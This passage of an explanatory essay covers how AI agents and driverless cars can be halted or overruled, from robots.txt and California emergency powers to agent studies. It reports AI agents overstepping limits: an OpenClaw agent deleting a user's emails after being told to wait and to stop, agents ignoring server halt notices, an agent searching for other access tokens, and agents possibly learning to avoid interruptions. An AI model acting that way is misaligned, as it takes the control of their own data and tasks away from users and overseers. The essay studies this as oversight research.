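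The file costs almost nothing, and a crawler that respects it reads the refusal before requesting the forbidden page. Even a small site can therefore object in advance, without hiring a lawyer or knowing who runs the crawler.

But the file cannot stop anyone. Like Wikipedia's opt-out tag, it works only if the software looks for it and obeys, and under the published standard its rules are not a form of access authorisation. A rule for ShopBot also has no effect on a program that identifies itself as Chrome. Browsers do not normally check the file when a person opens a page, and an agent's maker can argue that its product is a browser doing what its user asked. To enforce a refusal, the site has to recognise the agent and block it, which it can do only if the agent identifies itself or unintentionally reveals what it is.

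The rules are also crude. The Philadelphia police could have used robots.txt to declare their homicide tip form off limits, and a test program that checked the file would then not have sent them a false tip. But the same rule would have applied to an agent helping a real witness with the form. The format lets a site allow or disallow an address, but the site can't use it to accept tips only from agents that name the person they act for.

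Only the site's owner can publish the file. An airline could use it to keep every agent out of its booking pages, or to let them all in, but Ben cannot add a line about his own seat.

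## Driverless cars and the officials who can stop them

A robots.txt file lets a site owner refuse an agent in advance, but nothing forces the agent to obey. California gives its emergency services a stronger power over driverless cars. A police officer or firefighter can order a company's driverless car to stop, move or leave the area while it is running, and the company must have staff ready to carry out the order.

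A driverless taxi is an agent in the sense used here because the passenger picks the destination and the software chooses every turn, lane change and stop. Waymo, which provides more than half a million rides a week, develops the software and runs the fleet. The people affected include pedestrians, drivers, road workers and anyone waiting for an ambulance.

### Orders to one car or a whole fleet

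Before these powers existed, firefighters sometimes had to improvise. In January 2023, a car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, approached the hoses at a San Francisco fire, and firefighters stopped it by breaking its front window. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can’t Run from the Law* (2026) also mentions driverless taxis that stalled in busy intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles.

California passed a law in September 2024 to deal with such encounters. Its main powers, in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (published by FindLaw), took effect on 1 July 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added detailed rules in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which received final approval in April 2026.

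Suppose a driverless taxi is blocking the entrance to a burning building, and a fire captain needs to get an engine past it. The car must have a device that lets her talk to the company's remote staff, and someone must answer within 30 seconds. She can also call a dedicated phone line with the same time limit. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, move it as she directs or let her move it herself. If the car has an override system that can be used at the scene, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and training in its use.

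Torres can prepare for this before a fire. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each company to publish a plan for emergency crews and review it at least once a year. The plan explains how to approach the car, tell whether it is driving itself, cut its power and help passengers out.

A dispatcher can also keep the whole fleet out of an area by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message", which specifies the area and how long the cars should stay out. The company then has two minutes to send its fleet an instruction to leave or avoid the area, though a car stuck in traffic may take longer to get out. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its draft definition to match the law after commenters objected that the draft required more than the law did. The department's public announcement, *New Autonomous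 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the rule more strictly: cars inside the area must leave, no others may enter, and a violation can lead to restrictions on the company's permit.

The law gives the company no procedure for contesting a geofencing message before complying, but it does limit what officials can order. There must be an emergency, meaning a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action, and the dispatcher must base the order's duration on a reasonable assessment of that emergency. An official can extend the order if the danger lasts longer.

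An impostor could do a lot of damage with such a message, for example by clearing every driverless car out of a neighbourhood. Before using the system, an agency therefore notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. That gives the agency and the company time to agree on how to recognise a genuine message, although the law does not prescribe a method. The company must also certify that its cars meet industry standards for defending against false commands.

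### Notices of noncompliance

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice must identify the car, describe the alleged violation, state when and where it happened, and confirm that the car was driving itself. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's behaviour seemed dangerous.

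A notice does not stop the car and carries no automatic fine. In 2024 Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reported that critics complained the law left unclear what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to report one. The 2026 rules partly address this complaint. Under them, a notice can prompt the DMV to demand information from the company, and a company that breaks the reporting rules can lose its permit.

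Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, doubts that fines would add much, because several hundred dollars means little to a big company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he says that what matters is what happens after the violation. A notice can be more useful than a fine if the DMV uses it to spot a fault that affects thousands of cars running the same software.

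### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that a video of the second incident spread widely on social media.

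On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). It had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets, and the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

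Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had not involved any collisions or injuries, but the DMV did not have to wait for a collision or injury before acting. Its rules let it restrict a permit immediately when there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that someone could be severely injured before an investigation is complete. For less urgent problems, it must normally give 30 days' notice. After an immediate restriction, the company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

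The DMV had already tried the milder step of imposing restrictions after similar incursions on 18 May, and Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area of cars driving past ramp closure signs into active work zones, and a recall of about 4,000 vehicles. Waymo updated its software and began restoring freeway rides in late July. When cars entered another closure in November, the DMV had good reason not to rely on the earlier fix.

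This time, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore has the burden of proof, much as a US bank has to show that a customer authorised a disputed card payment.

The ban also means longer trips for some passengers, and others may choose a human driver who is more likely to crash. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so the total is weak evidence of how its cars handle a closed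 freeway lane. A restriction limited to freeways is easier to defend than a ban on the whole service, because it covers the roads where the fault appeared.

The new emergency powers could have done little in the moments before these incidents. A car at 60 miles an hour covers half a mile in the 30 seconds that remote staff have to answer a call. A planned construction closure is also not a sudden and unexpected event, and the law does not list road workers among the officials who can send a geofencing message. The workers on Route 101 had no way to stop a car in time if it failed to recognise the closure.

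### Stopping in a safe state

A safe state is one a system can stay in after it stops without creating a new danger. The DMV's rules for driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Companies must explain how a car would reach a controlled stop after a failure, including how it would move a safe distance out of the traffic lanes where feasible.

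Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but not always. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. It should have stayed where it was, even though it was blocking a lane. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The current rules require remote assistants to be able to stop a car in its path and keep it there.

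Captain Torres, by contrast, needs the taxi in front of her fire engine to move away from the entrance, so a command to stop would not help her. The taxi is stationary and unlikely to crash, so it may well meet the definition of a minimal risk condition, but it is in the way of people trying to put out a fire. California's law covers both cases by requiring remote staff to be able to immobilise a car or move it as an official directs.

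Stopping can be safe for one car but dangerous for a fleet, because dozens of cars stopped at intersections can block the streets that ambulances use. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled at intersections across the city. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that many had sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and the surge in requests caused delays. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that the cars had to come off the road.

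A driverless car can pull over to the roadside, but Ana's agent has no equivalent. If Ben halts it after it has given up the old seats but before it has bought the new ones, a safe state could mean recovering the old seats or completing the purchase, so the command has to specify what the agent should do with the unfinished booking. Ben may not know which option is still possible, so the agent or the company running it has to work that out. Software engineers have methods for leaving a task in a consistent state.

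### Who can command and who can complain

California's rules give people different powers depending on their role.

| Person or body | Power | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Police or firefighters near a car | Have remote staff stop or move it, or use an override system if it has one | Staff must answer within 30 seconds |
| Emergency officials, including dispatchers | Order the fleet to leave or avoid an area | The company must direct its fleet within two minutes |
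| A police officer who sees a violation | Issue a notice of noncompliance | The company must forward it within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent |
| The DMV | Restrict or suspend a permit | Immediately for an imminent hazard |
| Any member of the public | Report an incident to the DMV | None for a response |

Everyone in the table has some standing, but only officials can require the company to act. A credible report from the public, or a post on a public platform, can lead the DMV to ask the company for information. The DMV decides whether to ask, and the rules do not require it or the company to answer the person who complained.

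There are good reasons to give officials more power. They have training, a company can check who they are, and their employers can discipline them for misuse. They can also see things that the car's owner and passenger cannot, such as which street an ambulance needs next.

A person's role can be a poor guide to how much an action affects them. Suppose a driverless car stops across the ramp that Sofia uses to get her wheelchair from the road to the pavement. She has a stronger interest in moving the car than a police officer two streets away does, but she can only report it, and the car will have gone by the time anyone reads the report. She could call the police, who could use their own power, but she would have to wait in the road until they did.

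The same tiers would work badly for Ben. No official watches over flight bookings, so if only officials could command an agent, Ben could do nothing but complain after losing his seat.

### When members of the public stop the cars

Driverless cars are programmed to avoid hitting people, so a person can usually stop one by standing in front of it. In July 2023 members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco activist group, found it easier to keep Waymo and Cruise cars stopped by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The cars didn't move until someone removed the cones. The group opposed a planned expansion of driverless taxi services and complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. Waymo called the practice vandalism and said it would report it to the police.

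The cones halted individual cars and drew a lot of publicity, but California's utilities regulator approved the expansion on 10 August. The activists objected to the whole service, while the delays affected the people in each car or behind it. A stranded car could also block the buses and fire engines the group wanted to protect.

In the autumn of 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car stayed stopped while they blocked its path, so she was stuck until they left. A human driver might have reversed or found a way around. The car's cautious response to people in the road put her in danger, and an official public stop button would have made it even easier for the men to trap her.

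There is still a case for giving the public some power to stop a driverless car. A passer-by may see a child crouching behind a parked car before any sensor or remote worker does, and may have only seconds to act. Escalators have emergency stop buttons that anyone can press, and many trains have emergency brakes for passengers, with penalties for misuse. People who never agreed to share their street with driverless cars have a fair claim to some protection that doesn't depend on a police officer being nearby.

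The comparison with escalators has limits. An escalator stops in a known place, and the people on it can usually walk off. A car might stop on a railway crossing or in front of a hospital, and pressing a stop button on a freeway could cause a serious crash. Misuse would be hard to punish if the person walked away, although the car's cameras might help identify them. People could also organise to misuse the button, as about 50 people did with ride orders in 2025, when they sent Waymo cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco as a prank.

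A narrower power would avoid some of these problems. A member of the public could press a button to keep a stationary car from setting off for, say, 20 seconds while remote staff looked through its cameras and spoke to everyone involved. The button would not work on a moving car. Staff could then extend the hold if a child was behind the wheels, or release the car if someone was threatening the passenger. Bystanders would have time to be heard, but staff would decide whether the car stayed longer. Even 20 seconds could matter, though, to a passenger trying to escape an attacker. The company would also need enough staff to answer, or the hold would expire before anyone had looked.

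## Stopping an agent that is already running

Waymo's remote staff can halt a car when a firefighter asks them to. Someone running an agent on their own computer may have only a chat window, and in February 2026 Summer Yue found that this was not enough to stop hers. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Summer Yue's inbox

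Yue was using OpenClaw, the software that also ran TomWikiAssist, to sort her email. It ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and she could message it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then gave it access to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

An OpenClaw agent started deleting Yue's emails without asking. Willison reproduces her posts about it and describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to "trash EVERYTHING" from before 15 February except the emails on its list to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended every process on it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director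 handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted" to delete them. The public evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer said the story might not be real. But researchers have since reproduced the main failure, which makes her account easier to believe.

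Yue blamed a process called compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. At each step, the agent's software sends it the instructions, the earlier tool calls and their results. When this history nears the limit, the software has a model summarise it and continues with the summary in place of the older text. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, but her real one was large enough, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. The model still had the task of cleaning up an inbox, but apparently no longer had the instruction to wait.

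Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and she said she might have missed something.

### Why her messages failed

A user quoted by PC Gamer told Yue that the single word "stop" would have worked, but Yue never sent it by itself. OpenClaw compares each incoming message with a fixed list of phrases. If the whole message matches one of them, ordinary code aborts the run without involving the model. Otherwise, the message goes to the model.

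A test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, though its release notes do not mention her (OpenClaw, 2026). The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of her commands should work today, but a slightly different sentence might not.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that the software delivers any other message only after it has executed all the tool calls the model has just requested, and that it does not interrupt a call that is already running. Under other settings, messages wait until the whole run is over. One of the commands to Yue's inbox included the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old", so a single call may have covered many emails. Yue did not say which setting she used, so it is unclear whether the model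 ignored her messages or had not yet received them.

Ending the processes worked because a model only proposes tool calls, and the software on the Mac mini was executing them. Once that software stopped, the agent could take no further action, whatever the model had read or proposed. Ending the processes did not restore any emails the agent had already deleted.

### How instructions disappear

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation. They gave an agent an inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history exceeded 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not permit it to delete anything.

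In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models. None of them broke the rule it had been given when the full history was available, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. The models were much more likely to break a company's own rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases, than general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models tend to follow safety norms without being told to, but they cannot infer a company's spending limit.

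An objection from Ben would be just as easy to lose. "Ben works until eight on Friday" is a fact about one person and one trip, so a model that no longer has that sentence would have no reason to avoid the 7 a.m. flight. Ana's agent might accept his objection at noon, lose it when compacting its history at two, and rebook him on that flight at three.

Both papers propose that separate software keep such instructions out of the summary and add them back after each compaction. In Chen's main tests, this reduced violations to zero. Wang and colleagues built a program that finds the instructions automatically, and over 90% of them survived. Their program looks for instructions from the user, so a developer would have to extend it to cover objections from other people.

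### Where a halt can act

There are four main points at which someone can halt a running agent.

| Where the halt acts | What it depends on | What it can leave half done |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | The software delivers it in time and the model follows it | Little, if the model tidies up before stopping |
| A check before each tool call | The check sees the call and recognises that it should block it | Steps already taken, and any call already running |
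| Withdrawal of credentials | The service enforces the withdrawal | Work on that service, which the agent can now neither finish nor undo |
| Ending the process | Someone can reach the machine and find every process | Everything in progress, with no agent left to tidy up |

A message is the weakest of these methods, but it is the only one that can include a reason. If Ben writes that he works until eight, the agent can leave Ana on the early flight and look for a later seat for him. The model also has to decide whether to obey a message from someone who isn't its principal.

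A check before each tool call does not need the agent's cooperation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Low-risk calls, such as reading a file, run without review. For riskier calls, a separate model reviews the user's messages and the proposed call. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a call approved. It also does not receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection.

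This second model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. It then reasons at more length about any call it flagged. If it still flags the call as too dangerous, the software refuses the call and tells the agent to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

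Some of its rules protect other people. In one example based on Anthropic's incident log, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared system. That job could belong to someone else, so the check should block the call. The check would not help Ben, because it blocks actions the user has not authorised, and Ana authorised this one. He would need another rule, such as one that blocks any change to his ticket while his objection is open. Ordinary code could enforce this by comparing the ticket number in each call with a list of tickets that have open objections.

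Withdrawing credentials cuts the agent off from a service. An agent often gets into an email account with an access token, a code that the service issues to a program. The account holder can usually cancel the token from any device, so Yue might have been able to stop the deletions from her phone. The service can also cancel the token, without knowing where the agent is running. But the agent keeps running and may look for another way in. Anthropic's examples include an agent that started searching the computer for other tokens after a login error.

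Ending the process is the most reliable method for someone who can get to the machine. Yue could run to hers, but if Ana's agent runs on a company's servers, neither Ana nor Ben can reach them. Background processes may also keep running. OpenClaw's documentation says that stopping a run is not enough to end them, and tells users to ask the agent to do it. Ending the process also won't stop a request that has already reached an airline.

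A more forceful halt therefore isn't always better. If Ben objects after the agent has given up his old seat, cancelling the agent's access to the airline could stop it from getting the seat back. It would be safer to block new bookings first and cancel access only after someone has dealt with the unfinished booking.

### Undoing a half-finished booking

Database engineers have long dealt with tasks that stop halfway. A database usually treats a set of changes as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. To guarantee this, it may lock the records involved until the transaction finishes. But if a task takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait.

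In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long task into a series of shorter transactions, T1, T2 and so on. Each takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, that tries to undo it. If the task stops after T2, the system runs C2 and then C1. Compensating transactions do not pay anyone for harm.

Suppose Ana's agent divides the change of travel plans into three steps:

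| Step | Action | Compensating transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay the hotel €30 for early check-in | Cancel it for a full refund |
| 2 | Pay the airline €40 to move both passengers to the 7 a.m. flight | Move them back, which is free for 24 hours, but the airline keeps the €40 |
| 3 | Move the taxi from the afternoon to the morning | Move it back to the afternoon |

Ben's objection arrives after step two, so the software does not start step three and has nothing to undo for the taxi. It moves both passengers back to the afternoon flight and then cancels the early check-in. Ana and Ben have their original plans again, but Ana has lost €40.

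The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the software cancelled the early check-in first and then found the afternoon flight full, the passengers would still arrive in the morning but have to wait hours for their rooms.

The afternoon flight could well be full, because someone may already have bought Ben's old seat. If it is, the compensating transaction fails, and the software has to try something else, such as completing Ana's trip and finding Ben a seat on another flight. The agent could reduce this risk by changing the hotel and taxi first and the flight last. If someone objected after the first two steps, reversing them would cost nothing, assuming that the taxi firm also allows free changes.

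Undoing everything may also be more than Ben wants. He objects only to his own seat, and Ana would rather keep the early flight. The best solution is probably to split the booking, but a list of compensating transactions includes that option only if someone has thought of it. The software can use the list to return to a safe state, and Ana and Ben can then decide what to do.

Garcia-Molina and Salem have the database system keep the log and run the compensating transactions, so the system can undo the steps even if the program that requested them has crashed. An agent's software could likewise record how to undo each call before executing it, and store that record where it will survive if someone ends the agent's process. For a deleted email, the record could be an instruction to move the message out of the trash. For a sent email, the best available entry would be a correction to the recipient.

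### How closely users watch

Someone has to notice a problem before they can halt an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

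Experienced users also interrupted a larger share of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but these users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. They may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

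Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of the stops were to get approval before an action. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

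Possible effects on other people were not among the common reasons on either side. The data come mainly from programming, where a mistake often stays on the user's own computer until they publish the code. But Claude asked only the user questions, so asking Ana similar ones would not have revealed Ben's night shift.

An outsider would also need more time than most of these turns provide. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January, when Anthropic recorded its highest figures, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 45 minutes, and Ben could miss a turn of that length while in a meeting.

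### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of these actions were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that people were careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

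Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automatic check the default. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

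People do pay attention to some requests. The same users who rejected 3% of individual permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan describes the agent's goal, while a permission prompt may contain only a line of code. Users also see plans less often.

Affected people may also ignore notices if they get too many. Ben would probably read "Ana's agent plans to move you to the 7 a.m. flight", since it is about him and he rarely gets such messages. He would be less likely to read the twentieth notice of the day about a shared calendar. A company that notified everyone of every tool call could claim to have given people a chance to object, while making them much less likely to do so.

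### What models do with an interruption

Even if a message reaches the model in time, the model has to change what it is doing. Zou, Miao and colleagues built a test of this called InterruptBench, released in April 2026 and described in *When Users Change Their Mind*. It uses 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The researchers rewrote each task so that the first request was incomplete, wrong or too detailed, and a later message from the user fixed it. The agent could not give the right answer without this message, which by default arrived 60% of the way through its work.

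When the message added a missing requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44%, Haiku 4.5 about 38%, DeepSeek-V3.1 30%, a Qwen3 model 26% and Mistral Large 3 23%. In another experiment, the missing information came in up to three messages. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
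|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 21 | 36 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 15 | 33 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 19 | 33 | 39 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The scores rise because each message contains information the agent needs. Zou and colleagues compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the missing information, so the scores do not measure how much harm the interruptions do. A fairer comparison would include agents given the full request at the start. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

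In one of the failures, a user asked whether it was quicker to walk or drive to a university, then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent may have acknowledged the message, but it left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong route. An agent could make the same mistake with Ben by replying "Understood, I won't move you" while a change to his ticket was still waiting in the airline's system. Ben would need to see the booking itself to know that his objection had worked.

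An earlier study, *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025), interrupted open models while they were reasoning about maths and programming problems. After 10% to 90% of a model's usual reasoning, the researchers forced it to answer at once, asked it to hurry, or changed the problem.

Models forced to answer early sometimes continued their reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, they put the reasoning in code comments. When asked to hurry, some models gave up on hard problems almost immediately and answered wrongly. When the problem changed late in the process, accuracy fell by up to 60%, often because the model treated the correction as suspect and kept working on the original problem.

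On the easier maths problems, the researchers removed this last difficulty by inserting a sentence, written as if it were the model's own thought, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user. Every update in this experiment was real. In an agent, the software should insert such a sentence only after checking who sent the message, because otherwise the model would trust an impostor's message just as much.

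The usage study, InterruptBench and the reasoning experiments examine only interruptions by the principal, who has the right to change the task. Neither benchmark includes an order to abandon the task. Ben's objection may well be harder for an agent to handle than a correction from Ana, because the agent has to stop part of what Ana asked for while still working for her.

### Training agents not to avoid interruption

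Interruptions during training can teach an agent to avoid them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They imagined a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a human stops it and brings it in. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for fetching boxes, 6 for sorting them, and nothing for a trip that a human interrupts. If it rains half the time, going outside earns an average of 5 points, which is less than sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days.

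Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to accept interruptions but learn as if they would never happen again. They proved that Q-learning, a common training method, already has this property if the agent keeps exploring enough. Q-learning estimates the value of going outside by assuming that the robot will then take its best available action, so being forced back in does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even a forced one, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

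The proof does not cover the methods that developers commonly use to train language models as agents. It also concerns only what an agent learns from interruptions, so it cannot ensure that a stop message gets through, and Yue's did not. An agent could also learn to avoid objections from outsiders, just as it could learn to avoid interruptions. If a developer rewards an agent for completing bookings quickly, and people like Ben cause delays by objecting when they are notified, the agent could learn to send fewer notices or to word them so that nobody objects.

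## When a stranger tells an agent to stop

Suppose Ben learns that Ana's agent plans to move him to the 7 a.m. flight. He writes to the agent, "This is Ben. I work until eight on Friday, so please don't change my ticket." The agent's software passes his email to the model as text, as it does with web pages and the rest of Ana's mail. Ben is not the agent's principal, so the agent has no duty to obey him.

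A prompt injection can arrive the same way. Someone who wants to disrupt Ana's trip could send an identical email and sign it "Ben". If the agent obeys every such message, anyone who can email it can stop it, but Ben loses his flight if the agent ignores them all, even though he objected in time.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages, and tool output. An email that an agent opens is tool output, so Ben's message has the lowest rank. This ranking makes models more resistant to prompt injection, but it also gives Ben's message the same rank as an attacker's.

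*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, defines principals as "those whose instructions Claude should give weight to" and contrasts them with people whose interests deserve weight, such as third parties. Under the constitution, a model should treat instructions in an email as information, not commands, but should still consider the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests.

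The first version of OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, had a similar rule in 2024. Models had to treat instructions in tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow" (quoted in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*). On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is care, which includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Under a new section on human oversight, models should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). The same article quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice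 (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

The agent could help Ben just by treating his message as information. It may decline his request but can still use the fact he reported. Ana asked the agent to get both of them to the wedding earlier, and the early flight won't do that if Ben is still at work when it leaves. To serve Ana well, the agent should at least tell her what he wrote.

### When a server asks an agent to leave

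Agents do not always pass on such messages or act on them. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how agents respond when a server they are using signals them to withdraw. The server sends a line in a fixed format, called the Recuse Signal, followed by an explanation in ordinary English. The signal can be "deny" (do not start), "throttle" (go slowly), "warn" (acknowledge the notice and continue) or "halt" (stop after having started). Like robots.txt, the signal does not itself block anything.

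In the access experiments, agents had to log in to a server and report how much disk space was free. Their login details worked, so only the notice gave them a reason to leave. In a first test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five attempts, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its attempts. Without the notice, the OpenAI models completed the task every time.

Munirathinam then ran 20 attempts with each of five models and found larger differences. The table also includes the later trials in which the halt signal appeared in the output of the agent's own commands.

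| Model | Withdrew when told not to start | Stopped when told to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

Llama registered the notice in only three of its 20 attempts, mostly because its output was garbled, so its result is weak evidence of whether it would leave.

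The agents distinguished between the signals. None withdrew in the 176 trials where they saw a "throttle" or "warn" notice. But "throttle" did not measurably slow them down, and no agent mentioned a warning to its operator. Ana's agent would fail Ben in the same way if it read his email and carried on without telling her.

In another variation, the agent's instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five attempts, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. GPT-4o may well have been right to proceed, since an owner can make an exception to a general notice. But Ana has no such authority over Ben's seat, so her agent should not treat her approval as permission to override his objection.

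### When the agent has already started

In the halt experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes and then write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, the test software delivered a halt notice that gave an operator's request as the reason. In 20 trials it added the notice to the command's output, and in another 20 it sent the same text as a message in the conversation. A further 20 trials had no halt notice.

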